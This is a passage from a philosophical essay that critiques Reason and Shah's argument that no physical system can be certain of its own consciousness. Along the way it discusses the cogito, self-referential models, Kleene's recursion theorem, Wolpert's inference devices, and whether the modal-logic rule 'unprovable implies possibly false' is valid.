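Causal emergence, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, is consistent with supervenience. It uses information theory to find the scale at which a system's elements or states depend on one another most strongly, which need not be the smallest scale. The Intrinsic Perspective's *A primer on causal emergence* explains that once everything about the lower scale is fixed, everything about the higher scale follows. So a scientist can hold that the brain's large-scale states have the stronger causal connections and still accept physicalism.

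The point about measurement resembles a mistake that critics attribute to the "New Emergentists". *Emergence* reports the complaint that they cite the practical difficulty of deriving a large system's properties as evidence that those properties are new in a deeper sense. Reason and Shah mean more than a practical difficulty, but whether an instrument could detect consciousness is still a question about what observers can find out, while supervenience is about what the physical facts fix. A physicalist can accept that no outside measurement will ever directly confirm which brain states are conscious, and still hold that the brain states determine whether consciousness is present.

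The formal part of the paper starts with a function ω. According to the definition quoted by Closer To Truth, a system performs ω if it can observe that its own state at some time "is not NULL". Reason later treats this as equivalent to determining that one is not in a dreamless sleep. Reason and Shah argue that performing ω requires a second function, ξ, which certifies that the processes involved are physically real. Verifying ξ then requires applying ξ to itself, so the system would need the result of ξ before it could perform ξ.

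In the 2019 proof M had to establish that its process was accurate. Here it has to establish that its processes are physically real, which seems a stranger requirement. George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century philosopher who denied that matter exists, could presumably tell that he was awake without certifying that anything was physically real. Reason and Shah can say that if physicalism is true, he was awake because of physical processes, whether he believed in them or not. But requiring him to certify those processes repeats the checking premise.

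They derive Theorem 1a from ω and ξ. It states that no physical system with humanlike reasoning can perform ω or be recorded asserting "I am self-certain". Theorem 1b extends this to any model that supervenes on a physical system. Otherwise, they say, a recording device would have to be in two contradictory states at once. They appear to reason that the device would record the assertion if a conscious macrostate led to it, but that by Theorem 1a the same device, attached to the underlying physical system, would record no such assertion.

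Theorem 1b relies on supervenience in Kim's sense rather than on any process, and this is the paper's main addition. A limit on what the microstates allow also limits whatever supervenes on them, just as there is no traffic jam if the positions of the cars rule one out. But that limit has to come from Theorem 1a, whose proof is a version of the 2019 regress. Anyone who rejects the 2019 proof because M need not certify its own processes can reject Theorem 1a for the same reason, which would leave Theorem 1b with no limit to extend.

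### Merricks and the missing foot

The philosopher Trenton Merricks also argues that consciousness does not supervene on microphysics, but without appealing to certainty or a regress. Moran's *Living without microphysical supervenience* sets out and defends his argument. Merricks rejects the doctrine that composite objects share all their intrinsic properties if their atoms are alike and arranged alike. An intrinsic property is roughly one that a thing has whatever its surroundings, such as a coin's mass but not its being in someone's pocket.

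Mary and Martha are alike atom for atom. Mary then loses her left foot, which makes her a duplicate of Martha-Minus, all of Martha except the left foot. Mary is still conscious. If Martha-Minus were conscious too, then by the same reasoning so would countless other large parts of Martha, such as all of her except one finger. Merricks finds it absurd that so many conscious beings would be where Martha is, and concludes that Martha-Minus is not conscious. Mary and Martha-Minus are then atom-for-atom duplicates that differ in consciousness. He takes consciousness to be intrinsic, because a universe containing nothing but one conscious being makes sense, and infers that the supervenience doctrine is false.

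Some philosophers reply that Martha-Minus does not exist. Moran objects that it would be arbitrary to deny that she exists and still accept heads and hands. Others reply that consciousness is not intrinsic, and one scientific theory, integrated information theory, supports them. It identifies consciousness with having a maximum amount of integrated information. Blackmon (2021), in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, points out that whether a system has the maximum depends on how it compares with others, just as being the tallest person in a room depends on who else is there. On this theory, too, a physical duplicate of a conscious system may not be conscious.

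Merricks' argument threatens physicalism less than Reason's does. Mary's atoms match Martha-Minus's, but their surroundings differ because Martha-Minus has a foot attached to her. A physicalist can count such relations as physical facts and still hold that every mental difference requires a physical one. Reason's conclusion would rule out this position too, because she denies that anything objective, inside or outside the body, could fix all of a person's mental states.

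Moran accepts Merricks' argument but denies that it shows consciousness to be something over and above the atoms. He relies on grounding, the relation between two facts when one holds in virtue of the other. On his view, Mary is conscious in virtue of how her atoms are arranged. Martha-Minus's atoms are arranged the same way, but she is the wrong kind of thing to be conscious, perhaps because she is only a part of a person. Being a person is a background condition that allows the arrangement of Mary's atoms to make her conscious, rather than part of what makes her conscious. Similarly, a signature may make a contract binding only if the signer is an adult, but the contract is binding because of the signature, not the signer's age.

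To say this, Moran has to give up the attractive principle that grounding always generalises. If a man is handsome in virtue of his symmetrical features and green eyes, for example, it seems that anyone else with the same face must be handsome for the same reason. On Moran's view, though, things of different kinds can share a feature that makes only one of them conscious.

If he is right, consciousness can fail to supervene on microphysics and still be wholly due to it. The most cautious conclusion in the 2021 paper, as quoted by Closer To Truth, is that at least some states of any humanlike conscious system do not supervene on physical states. That claim alone would not imply dualism. But grounding would not reconcile physicalism with the full 2019 theorem, in which Reason concludes that self-certainty cannot *depend* on any objectively real process. A state that Mary has in virtue of her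 atoms depends on them. A physicalist who wants to keep self-certainty therefore has to stop the regress itself, and if that can be done, Reason's argument no longer requires giving up supervenience.

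## Statements and models in which a system refers to itself

In the *First Meditation*, Descartes supposes that a powerful and cunning spirit is doing everything it can to deceive him, so the sky, the earth and his own hands might all be illusions. In the *Second Meditation*, he concludes that the spirit cannot deceive him about his own existence, because he has to exist in order to be deceived. "I am, I exist" is therefore true whenever he says or thinks it. He adds that he is certain of this only for as long as he is thinking.

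The regress of checking might stop at the question "Do I exist?" Suppose the green lamp on the robot's chest now means YES to that question. Nobody has tested the circuit, and it may be stuck on YES. The lamp still can't be lit wrongly, because without a robot there is no lamp. This leaves only the four of the eight arrangements of circuits and facts in which the robot exists. The lamp is lit in two of those four, and YES is the right answer in both.

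### The Cartesian lemma

Reason anticipated this move in 2019. She grants that a physical system M could argue as Descartes did, and claim that the accuracy of the process behind its answer doesn't matter because the mere existence of the process settles the question. She sets out the argument as a syllogism:

1. If M is asking "Does M exist?", then M exists.
2. M is asking "Does M exist?"
3. So M exists.

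She challenges line 2. M has to establish that it is asking the question, which requires answering another YES/NO question with another evidence function. M can't be certain that it is performing that function without performing a third, and so on without end.

She then argues that even an endless series would not help. Let S be the set of all the functions that a physical process P performs. Each function has the entry 1 if P actually performed it and 0 if P did not. If P doesn't exist, every entry is 0, and she holds that this is always logically possible. Suppose M asks "Does P exist?" If the function that answers this question is in S, its entry may be 0, so P may never have performed it. If the function is not in S, P did not perform it, because S contains every function P performs. Her conclusion, the Cartesian lemma, is that no physical system with humanlike reasoning can ever be certain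 that it has performed any evidence function.

She writes that if people were physical systems, they could never be certain that they were not dead, in the sense of not existing at all. She knows of no philosopher or cognitive scientist who has been willing to endorse this conclusion, and she expects it to make human self-certainty harder to deny.

The step from the row of zeros to M's uncertainty confuses two kinds of possibility. It is metaphysically possible that P never existed, because the factory might never have built M. But M is uncertain of its own existence only if it can't rule out, on its evidence, a world without M. Reason counts a world as epistemically available to M when M cannot rule out "that M exists in such a world". For a world without M, M can rule this out by logic alone. M could exist without P if some other process produced its answer, but the answer "I exist" would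 still be true.

### Thinking "I exist" as an act

Whether M needs line 2 depends on what kind of argument the cogito is. Hintikka (2021), in *Cogito, ergo sum*, the Portuguese translation of a paper he published in 1962, denies that Descartes deduced his existence from a premise. In standard logic "a thinks" implies "a exists", but only because standard logic assumes that every name refers to something real. Hamlet thought about many things, but it doesn't follow that he existed. Under that assumption, anyone who accepts "I think" in this form has already accepted "I exist". The deduction would also work equally well with "I walk" as its premise, as Descartes' contemporary Pierre Gassendi objected.

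Hintikka starts instead from the sentence "De Gaulle does not exist". The sentence itself is fine, and a newspaper might one day print something like it. But if Charles de Gaulle says it, he defeats his own purpose, because anyone who recognises him can see that it is false. Hintikka calls a sentence existentially inconsistent for a person to utter if adding "and that person exists" to it produces a contradiction. "I do not exist" is existentially inconsistent for everybody, since "I" refers to whoever is speaking. Its opposite, "I exist", verifies itself whenever someone says or thinks it. In a later chapter, *The cartesian cogito, epistemic logic and neuroscience*, Hintikka (1989) compares Descartes to Mark Twain, who said that the rumours of his death were exaggerated.

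On this reading, thinking produces the certainty of existing roughly the way playing an instrument produces music. M has to think, but it does not first have to prove that it is thinking.

Reason considers a similar view, that the cogito is an intuition and not a syllogism, and replies that M must still establish that it is asking the question. This is the checking premise again, but it has less force here than it had for consciousness. A circuit stuck on YES could make a robot wrongly conclude that it is conscious, but a robot can't be wrong when it concludes that it exists. If a fault makes M conclude that it is asking a question when it has asked nothing, line 2 is false, but M still exists.

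A system can make a self-verifying statement without being certain of it. A child who guesses that 1,001 is not prime can't be wrong, but is still guessing. Similarly, a robot that could only light a lamp meaning "I exist" would not be certain of anything. Hintikka accepts a similar need for understanding. When de Gaulle says "De Gaulle does not exist", his audience sees the absurdity only if it knows who is speaking, and a thinker has to understand how the word "I" works to grasp the cogito.

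So M must also understand that nobody can think "I exist" falsely. That is a point of logic, and Reason allows M to rely on its logic in the preprint of her modal-logic proof. A system that thinks "I exist" and understands why the thought can't be false seems to have everything Descartes had.

A system that thinks "I exist" is guaranteed to be right only while the thought lasts. Mitton (1972), in *Professor Hintikka on Descartes' "Cogito"*, raised the case of a recorded "I am alive", which need not be true when somebody plays it. A log entry reading "I exist" may likewise outlast the machine that wrote it.

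### A reversed process that makes no sense

In a footnote to the modal-logic preprint, Reason concedes that her usual method fails for the cogito. The method relies on a reversed process R, which answers YES when the truth is NO. She writes that it makes no sense to define a process that wrongly tells its owner that the owner exists.

This concession makes Milestones 3 and 4 of the 2019 proof false as she states them. According to Milestone 3, every accurate process has a possible reversed twin, and Milestone 4 extends this result to every YES/NO question. But "Do I exist?" has no reversed twin. An engineer could still build a machine that wrongly answers NO, but that possibility gives a system that has answered YES no reason for doubt. "I exist" is an exception because of what it means, which also conflicts with the main text of the preprint, where she argues that the meaning of the proposition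 makes no difference because the contradiction comes from its syntax.

Her repair is to consider whether processes exist instead of whether they are accurate, and she refers readers back to the Cartesian lemma. The possible error is now that no process gave M any answer, rather than that a process gave it a wrong one. But one can doubt an answer without doubting that something produced it. If physicalism is true, M cannot be in its YES state unless some process put it there, so if no process did, M is not in that state and has made no mistake.

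The 2019 theorem covers every proposition, so if a physical system can be certain that it exists, the theorem is false in its general form. The impossibility claim would then need a separate argument that consciousness is not another exception. This does not show that M can be certain of being conscious, since a stone also exists, and a program without experiences could truthfully print "I exist".

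### The Three Worlds Problem

The preprint opens with a thought experiment about consciousness itself. Reason takes P to be the proposition "I am not currently in a dreamless sleep" and Q to be the proposition that the physical process necessary for P exists and works correctly. She then lists three worlds that M might be in for all it knows:

| World | P: not in a dreamless sleep | Q: the necessary process exists and works |
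|---|---|---|
| W1 | True | False |
| W2 | True | True |
| W3 | False | False |

Physicalism makes P depend on Q, which rules out W1. But M may not know that physicalism is true, so W1 stays on the list. P is false only in W3, so M can be certain of P only if it can rule out W3.

If physicalism is true, some physical process X has to rule out one of the three worlds. But X might be faulty. The list now contains a W2 in which X works and a W3 in which X has failed, so there are still three worlds. Adding a process X1 to check X gives a W2 in which both work and a W3 in which both have failed. (She prints Q as false in this last W2, which appears to be a slip.) She concludes that no number of physical processes can reduce the three worlds to two, however those processes operate.

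The description of W3 covers two different situations. In the ordinary one, M is in a dreamless sleep and isn't considering anything. Nobody in that situation mistakenly believes that she is awake, so it doesn't involve the error that M has to rule out. Someone who is wondering whether she is in a dreamless sleep is clearly not in this situation. In the stranger one, M has no experiences, but an unconscious process in M considers whether M is in a dreamless sleep and reaches the answer "I am not in a dreamless sleep". The argument needs this second situation because only it contains a false answer.

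P differs from "I exist" because something might give an answer without being conscious, whereas nothing can give an answer without existing. P verifies itself as "I exist" does if considering the question means consciously considering it, but not if it only means processing it.

Some of Reason's correspondents argued that a system must exist to wonder whether it exists. Reason calls this the fallacy of the Cartesian spectator, a term she takes from the philosopher Peter Slezak. An observer can see that a system pondering its own existence must exist, but the system may not be aware that it is pondering. Any belief it has about its pondering then raises another Three Worlds Problem.

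Her warning is fair when someone infers a machine's certainty from the activity in its circuits. It matters more for P than for "I exist". The answer "I exist" is true whether or not the system is aware of its own pondering, but an observer who could see only the processing could not tell a conscious thinker from an unconscious one.

The conscious woman in bed can rule out W3 if her experience is part of her evidence, as Chalmers suggested. The Three Worlds Problem does not settle whether it is, because its lists record whether P, Q and the checking processes are in order but not what evidence M has. If the lists included M's experiences as evidence, W3 would differ from the other two worlds because M has no experiences there, and a conscious M could rule it out without a further process.

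Reason also calls the problem "in effect" the Gödel sentence of any self-aware physical system that can reason intelligently. The comparison is loose, since Gödel's sentence refers to its own provability, while P does not refer to M's certainty. A closer match is the sentence "M is not certain of this sentence". If M were certain of it, the sentence would be true, so M would not be certain of it. Therefore M is not certain of it, and the sentence is true. This is a real limit on M, but the same reasoning applies if we replace M's name with any person's, whether that person is a brain, a soul or both.

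### Models that contain themselves

"I exist" refers to a thinker without describing it. In another argument, the technology entrepreneur Nova Spivack claims that consciousness requires a complete description of oneself and that no computer can have one. He published this argument on his own website, in guides to a formal paper he wrote.

Spivack, in *A Step-by-Step Guide to Why Consciousness Transcends Computation*, says that a system has "perfect self-containment" if it contains a full representation of its own current state, including that representation. He sets four requirements. The self-model must cover everything, must not contradict itself, must leave nothing out by simplifying, and must describe the present state instead of a past one. His argument then runs:

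1. Some beings have perfect self-awareness, in which awareness is its own complete object.
2. Perfect self-awareness requires perfect self-containment.
3. No system equivalent to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can have perfect self-containment.
4. So these beings are not purely computational.

He infers that another kind of information processing must exist. He calls it "transputation" and defines it only as whatever makes perfect self-containment possible. He then concludes that reality has a self-referential foundation.

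In *The Fundamental Proof That Consciousness Transcends Computation*, Spivack supports line 3 mainly with a regress he calls the "box-in-a-box" problem. A computer's model of itself is part of the computer, so the model must include a model of the model, which must include another, and so on. A finite system doesn't have room for all these models.

If this were right, it would rule out too much. The regress arises in any finite system, whether or not it is a computer, so a finite system that used transputation would also run out of room.

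A description can cover itself without containing a smaller copy of itself, so there is no infinite regress of copies. For example, "This sentence has five words" correctly states its own length without containing a second sentence.

### Programs that print themselves

A program can have a complete copy of its own code. The trick also works in English:

Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

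Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction again. The phrase needs to appear only twice, once as an order and once as the text the order acts on. Programmers have used the same method to write programs that print their own code in many languages.

The American logician Stephen Kleene proved a much more general result, the recursion theorem, in 1938. Let f be any computable rule that takes the code of a program and an input. Then there is a program e such that, for every input x,

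e(x) = f(e, x)

For any computation f that a computer can run on a program's code, there is a program e that outputs the result of running f on its own code. For example, e prints its own code if f returns the code unchanged, and outputs its own length if f counts the characters.

The proof constructs a program e that computes f(e, x) on any input x. For any program p that takes two inputs, let D(p) be the program that receives x and runs p on (p, x). Let q be the program that receives p and x and computes f(D(p), x), and let e be D(q). By the definition of D, running e on x means running q on (q, x). By the definition of q, the result is f(D(q), x), which is f(e, x). The construction uses q twice and then stops, so there is no endless series of copies.

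Spivack could reply that a running computer is more than its code. A self-printing program contains its instructions, but he requires a model of the computer's entire present state, including the memory that changes as the program runs.

### A complete self-model in three bits

A very small system can meet that requirement too. For example, a system of three switches, a, b and c, each set to 0 or 1, has eight possible states. We can treat a and b as a register and read its contents as the statement "the whole state is (a, b, 0)".

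| Register | What it means | If c = 0 | If c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | The whole state is (0, 0, 0) | Correct | Wrong |
| 0, 1 | The whole state is (0, 1, 0) | Correct | Wrong |
| 1, 0 | The whole state is (1, 0, 0) | Correct | Wrong |
| 1, 1 | The whole state is (1, 1, 0) | Correct | Wrong |

Suppose the system is in state (0, 1, 0). The register contains 0 and 1, which means that a is 0, b is 1 and c is 0. This describes the entire present state, including the register. The description meets all four requirements in a system that any computer can simulate. There is no regress, because the register's contents specify what the register contains, and the rule for reading them gives the value of the third switch.

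A two-bit register in a three-bit system cannot be right about the whole system in all eight states. It has only four possible contents, so each must occur in two states and can correctly describe only one of them. In general, a register of k bits in a system of n bits can correctly describe the whole state in at most 2<sup>k</sup> of the 2<sup>n</sup> possible states. A register as large as the system could be right every time, but only because each state would then count as a model of itself, as would the position of a light switch.

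An engineer could build the system so that c always stays at 0, and the register would then always be right. But if a fault changed c to 1, the register would look the same. Caplain and Reason had already raised this difficulty, that a correct record is not enough to show that it is correct. The difficulty does not depend on infinite models.

One can fairly object that the register's meaning comes from outside, since nothing about two switches makes them a statement about a third, and that nobody would call this system aware. But this objection is about what gives a machine's states their meaning, and the regress of models does not bear on that question.

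Spivack offers two more arguments for line 3. One uses the halting problem, the question of whether a program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single program can answer this correctly for every program and input. Spivack argues that a system with a perfect self-model could predict its own behaviour and so solve the problem for itself. But a system could have a complete model of its present state without being able to predict what it will do, just as a chess player can see every piece on the board without knowing who will win. Turing's theorem also doesn't rule out a particular program being right about whether it will stop. If fixed rules govern the three switches, for example, the system must either stop or return to an earlier state within eight steps, and anyone can work out which by hand. The other argument uses Gödel's theorem about consistency, but a system can contain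 a statement of its own consistency without proving it.

Line 2 is doubtful as well. People can be aware of being aware without knowing what every neuron in their brain is doing. Spivack says that in perfect self-awareness no part of awareness is hidden from itself. Even if that is true, it gives complete knowledge only of awareness, not of the whole system that has it. He relies on introspection and on reports from contemplative traditions, but a person who had missed something might not notice. In any case, self-certainty requires much less than complete self-knowledge.

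### Machines that detect consciousness

Self-reference also limits a machine's ability to detect consciousness in other machines. In *On The Computability of Detecting Machine Consciousness*, Hertel (2023) assumes, contrary to Caplain's conclusion, that some computations are conscious and others are not, whatever hardware runs them. He then proves that no program incapable of consciousness can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether running that program on that input produces consciousness.

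The proof resembles Turing's. Suppose that C is such a detector. We can then build a program D that takes the code of any program as input and uses C to check whether that program would be conscious when run on its own code. D stops if C outputs YES and runs a small conscious routine if C outputs NO. When D is run on its own code, C is wrong in both cases. If C outputs YES, D stops before anything conscious has happened, and if C outputs NO, D runs the conscious routine.

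The proof requires C to be incapable of consciousness. If C were conscious, D would be conscious too because C runs inside it, and the answer YES could then be right. Hertel leaves open whether a conscious detector could succeed.

He also considers detectors that need to judge only the first n steps of a program's run. He argues that such a detector is possible if consciousness obeys laws of physics and a computer can simulate those laws and register when they apply. The detector would itself become conscious by simulating a conscious program. No such detector is possible if it must be incapable of consciousness and must also finish in slightly fewer than n steps.

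Hertel notes that, with slight changes, his first proof works for virtually any property that some programs have and others lack, so the limit isn't special to consciousness. The theorem also doesn't prevent a machine from being certain that it is conscious, because it concerns a single method that must be right about every program. An unconscious detector could be right about every program that anyone runs, so long as nobody builds D and runs it on its own code.

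## The version in modal logic, built on inference devices

Reason's 2023 preprint opens informally with the Three Worlds Problem, then sets out a proof that she calls "formalizable", meaning detailed enough that translating each step into formal logic should be routine. Her earlier proofs had mixed metaphysical and epistemic possibility, and no agreed logic handles both. She now uses modal logic for metaphysical possibility and borrows a mathematical model of devices that answer questions for epistemic possibility.

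### The box and the diamond

Modal logic adds two symbols to ordinary logic. □A means "necessarily A" and ◇A means "possibly A". Either symbol can define the other, since a claim is possible just when its negation is not necessary:

◇A = ¬□¬A

Logicians interpret both symbols with models of possible worlds. In the simplest models, □A is true if A is true in every world, and ◇A is true if A is true in at least one. The formulas that are true in every such model are the theorems of S5, a system many philosophers use for metaphysical possibility.

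### Wolpert's inference devices

The model of an inference device comes from the physicist David Wolpert. His *Physical limits of inference* (2007) gives a single description that fits instruments that observe, computers that predict and equipment that records.

Let U be the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. A device is a pair of functions on U. The setup function X gives the device's configuration in each history, including the question it must answer, and the conclusion function Y gives its answer, YES or NO. The device infers a quantity Γ if, for every value Γ can take, there is a configuration such that the device correctly answers "Does Γ have this value?" in every history where it has that configuration.

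The robot with the green lamp could meet this definition for its own consciousness. Suppose U contains only these four histories:

| Robot's setting | Is the robot conscious? | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you conscious?" | Yes | Lit (YES) |
| "Are you conscious?" | No | Dark (NO) |
| "Are you unconscious?" | Yes | Dark (NO) |
| "Are you unconscious?" | No | Lit (YES) |

At each setting the lamp gives the correct answer whatever the facts are, so the robot infers whether it is conscious. The robot doesn't have to check its circuit, because the definition requires only correct answers.

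Wolpert proves that every device has a yes/no question whose answer it cannot infer. For the robot, one such question is "Will your lamp be dark?" To answer correctly, the robot would have to light its lamp exactly when the lamp is dark. Extra speed, memory or information doesn't help, and the result doesn't depend on chaos or quantum mechanics. Wolpert concludes that, in a limited sense, Laplace was wrong to think that a mind with enough knowledge of the present could predict the whole future.

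But Wolpert also proves that for every quantity, some device infers it, so this limit does not put any particular fact out of reach. By "device" he means a pair of functions, not a machine that anyone could build. If consciousness is such a quantity, some device infers it.

The limit does apply to the earlier example of a robot whose consciousness consists in its lamp being lit. The robot can't infer its own consciousness in Wolpert's sense, because it would need a setting at which it lights its lamp exactly when it is unconscious, which is when the lamp is unlit. Yet it is right whenever it answers YES to "Are you conscious?" Similarly, a person in a dreamless sleep can't correctly report being in one, but that doesn't reduce what she knows when awake.

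Wolpert calls some of his devices "self-aware", meaning that they have a third function, Q, which registers the question the device is answering. The term has nothing to do with experience. A computer together with the scientist who programs it counts as a self-aware device. Wolpert shows that a self-aware device with finitely many questions cannot ask everything about its own questions and answers. With ten questions and two possible answers to each, there are 20 combinations, and the device would need 20 questions to ask about them all.

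### The proof step by step

Reason keeps only a small part of this model. She considers an observer O, which is a physical system that enters a special state W(p), when working correctly, only if p is true. W(p) is O's YES to the question "Is p true?" She counts it as accurate and reliable if

□(W(p) → p)

In words, it is necessary that if O is in state W(p), then p is true. (She writes ~◇~ in place of the box.)

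A process is of type P if it takes O to W(p) exactly when p is true, and of type R if it does so exactly when p is untrue. Types P and R are, respectively, the working and reversed circuits of the 2019 proof. A process or property is *real* if two different observers correctly confirm it. Under the physicalism postulate, every subjective process implies a real one.

The last ingredient is what Reason calls a restricted axiomatisation. M, the physical system in the proof, may rely on the axioms of modal logic and whatever follows from them, but it has to find out everything else through processes of the kind just described. Reason holds that under this restriction a proposition is necessary only if it is a theorem. So if A is not a theorem, ◇¬A holds.

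The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that M relies on a real process X of type P to establish p. Then X is not of type R.
2. Since X is real, its not being of type R must also be a real property, which a second observer could confirm.
3. No observer can prove by logic alone that a second observer exists.
4. So M's conclusion that X is not of type R does not logically guarantee that X is not of type R. Likewise, W(p) does not logically guarantee p.
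5. By the restricted axiomatisation, ◇(W(p) ∧ ¬p). It is possible for M to be in its YES state when p is false.
6. M can reason in the same logic, so M can derive line 5 about itself.
7. Line 5 contradicts the definition of a reliable state, so M cannot accurately infer p.

Reason calls line 5 the principle of empiricism. It means that nobody can tell by logic alone whether a given physical process is of type P or type R.

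M might try to avoid the problem by adding "X is not of type R" as an axiom. Reason replies that, by the physicalism postulate, another real process must put M in the state of knowing this, and that process may also be of type R. She puts all the processes M needs in a set S and requires each to be of type P. She then considers a process X<sub>diagonal</sub>, which reports that no process in S is of type R.

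If X<sub>diagonal</sub> belongs to S, it is reporting on itself. When everything in S works, the report is true and X<sub>diagonal</sub> answers YES. When X<sub>diagonal</sub> is reversed, the report is false, but a reversed process answers YES to falsehoods. It answers YES in both cases, so its answer can't show whether it has been reversed. Reason says that if X<sub>diagonal</sub> does not belong to S, then S did not contain everything M needed.

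She concludes that no system that satisfies physicalism and can reason in modal logic can establish any empirical proposition. As a corollary, no physicalist theory can consistently describe a system that both reasons this way and can accurately determine that it is not in a dreamless sleep. She adds that both results concern theories of physical systems, not the systems themselves.

### Second observers and the set S

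Lines 2 to 4 derive M's possible error from the possible absence of other people. But a castaway's watch can keep good time when nobody else is there to read it, even though its accuracy would not then be a "real property" by Reason's definition. M cannot prove that someone else could confirm the process, but that is a different claim from the one in line 4.

The second half of the argument about X<sub>diagonal</sub> has a gap. Reason defined S as the processes that are sufficient to establish p, *on condition* that they all work. This definition doesn't require a report that they work. M needs such a report only if it must certify its processes before relying on them, which is the checking premise again.

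Reason adds that simply assuming X<sub>diagonal</sub> to be reliable would violate the physicalism postulate, but the assumption is compatible with the postulate. For example, a woman could be awake, with all her brain processes working and two neurologists correctly confirming every one of them. Each of her subjective processes would then come with a real process, as the postulate requires, and the assumption that her processes are reliable would be true.

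Some philosophers told Reason that physical processes need not all be objective. She replied by restating the theorem in terms of sets, with S now the set of theories in which all physical processes are objective. She argues that every theory in S is inconsistent with physicalism, even if physicalist theories outside S survive. She is right that denying the objectivity premise does not refute a theorem conditional on it. But the restatement gives the theorem no new support, and it gives no new argument against a physicalist who rejects the premise.

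### From "not provable" to "possibly false"

Line 5 depends on the rule that whatever logic cannot prove is possibly false. S5 does not contain this rule, and a single atomic sentence is enough to show it. (An atomic sentence is one with no logical parts, such as "Rex barks".)

Let p be an atomic sentence, such as "Rex barks". S5 does not prove p, since logic alone doesn't settle whether Rex barks. By Reason's rule, ◇¬p should then be a theorem. But ◇¬p is false in a model with only one world, in which p is true, because no world in that model makes p false. A formula that is false in some S5 model is not a theorem of S5, so ◇¬p is not a theorem.

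A second argument covers normal modal logics in general, including S5. Logicians usually require uniform substitution, which means that a theorem remains a theorem when any other sentence replaces one of its letters. *Modal logics of conjunctively closed provability predicates* (2026), for example, includes this condition in its definition of a modal logic. If ◇¬p were a theorem, replacing p with "r or not r" would make it a theorem that "r or not r" is possibly false. But every normal modal logic proves that "r or not r" is necessary, so the logic would contradict itself.

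The rule fails because the unprovability of A guarantees only that *at least one* model contains a world where A is false. ◇¬A is provable only if *every* model contains such a world.

Reason knows that her rule does not hold in general, and discusses a model much like the one above, with two worlds, P true in both and Q true in only one. She says that using such a model tacitly adds an extra axiom, that P is necessary, and that a restricted axiomatisation therefore excludes it. But the theorems of S5 are the formulas true in all its models, including those where P happens to be true in every world. Excluding those models leaves fewer in which a formula must be true, so more formulas become theorems and her restricted logic is stronger than S5.

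### Carnap's logic of logical necessity

In 1946 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap published a modal logic of the kind that Reason needs, in which □A means that A is logically true. He started from state-descriptions, each of which assigns true or false to every atomic sentence in a language. A language with two atomic sentences, "Rex barks" and "Tom sleeps", has four state-descriptions: both true, only the first, only the second, and neither. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rudolf Carnap* explains that an ideal language for this purpose has atomic sentences that are logically independent of one another, and a state-description for every possible world.

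□A is true if A holds in all the state-descriptions. Since "Rex barks" is false in two of the four, ◇¬("Rex barks") is logically true. The one-world model that caused trouble in S5 cannot arise, because the complete list of state-descriptions always includes some where "Rex barks" is false. However, uniform substitution fails in this logic. It is a theorem that "Rex barks" is possibly false, but replacing "Rex barks" with "Rex barks or Rex does not bark" gives a statement that is not a theorem.

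A recent version, in Łyczak's *First-order Logic with Being a Thesis Modal Operator* (2024), is closer to Reason's purpose. Łyczak reads the box as "is a theorem" and works in first-order logic, which adds "all" and "some" to the logic of whole sentences. His axioms include ¬□A for every A that has no modal symbols and is not a theorem of first-order logic, which is Reason's rule in another notation. To make these axioms true, he admits only models that contain a counterexample to every non-theorem, and each of these models has infinitely many worlds.

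In such a logic, "possible" means only that a statement is not contradictory in form. "Anna is a widow who has never married" counts as possible if "widow" and "married" are separate basic terms, because the contradiction comes from their meanings. In the same way, ◇(W(p) ∧ ¬p) means only that "M is in this state and p is false" is not contradictory in form, which holds even if M is the best instrument ever made.

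Wolpert's device has to be right only in every history that the laws of physics allow. Reason's reliable state, with the box read as Carnap read it, has to be right in every case that logic allows, including those in which the laws of physics fail. The robot in the table above meets Wolpert's standard but not Reason's.

On Carnap's reading, line 5 also does not use physicalism. W(p) → p is not a theorem of logic, so ◇(W(p) ∧ ¬p) follows without mentioning real processes or second observers. The same holds if W(p) is a state of an immaterial soul, since "this soul judges that it is conscious, but it is not" is not a formal contradiction either. The argument uses physicalism only later, when M tries to find out that its processes work.

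This creates a dilemma about what "accurately" means in the corollary about consciousness. If it means that logic guarantees the answer, then M cannot accurately determine that it is not in a dreamless sleep, but neither can any human being, with or without a soul. If it means that the answer is right and the evidence excludes error, line 5 gives no reason why M should fail.

### Reason's defence of the restriction

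Reason defends the restriction as a way to separate what M can know a priori from what it has to find out. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that some necessary truths, such as that water is H₂O, can be known only through investigation. Reason answers that these truths are not theorems of modal logic, so M may not start from them and has to discover them with its own processes.

This is a reasonable way to describe a thinker who starts from logic alone. Such a thinker won't be persuaded by the physicalist claim that an experience is identical with a brain state and could not have existed without it, because M has no logical proof of the identity. But physicalists never claimed that M knows a priori that it is conscious. M's certainty, if it has any, comes from evidence, which may rule out possibilities that logic alone leaves open. For example, a passenger standing in the Gare du Nord can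 agree that "Paris is not in France" is logically possible and still have no doubt about where he is.

Reason also relies on the restriction to dismiss attempts to make M more lifelike. One correspondent suggested that the relevant processes might be spread over a whole community of brains, and others said that evolution might have produced reliable ones. She replies that the restricted logic is monotonic, meaning that extra premises never remove a conclusion, so no further detail about M can overturn hers. This is correct if physicalism and M's abilities really contradict each other. But the only reason line 5 remains true however much M learns is that it was never about what M has learned.

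### Whether a machine could follow the proof

M has to be able to use the rule because it derives the possibility of its own error at line 6. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is a theorem. A program can list the theorems, but a sentence that has not appeared yet may still appear later.

Under Reason's rule, whenever a sentence A is not a theorem, ◇¬A is. If a program could list everything provable in a logic with this rule, we could find out whether any first-order sentence A is a theorem by running the program until either A or ◇¬A appeared. Church and Turing showed that no general method can decide this, so there is no such program. It follows that nobody can write down axioms and rules for the logic in a form that a computer could check. This is also true of Łyczak's system, because there is no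 general method for telling which sentences fall under his axiom about non-theorems.

The problem does not arise in propositional logic, which lacks "all" and "some", because a truth table settles whether any sentence is a theorem. The textbook *Modal Logic An Introduction to Its Syntax and Semantics* presents a propositional logic of logical necessity and proves it complete and decidable. But Reason specifies first-order predicate logic.

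She stipulates that M can use the restricted axioms and "all theorems deducible from them". If these include every application of her rule, M can do something that no computer can, so the theorem would not cover computers or humans whose reasoning a computer could reproduce.

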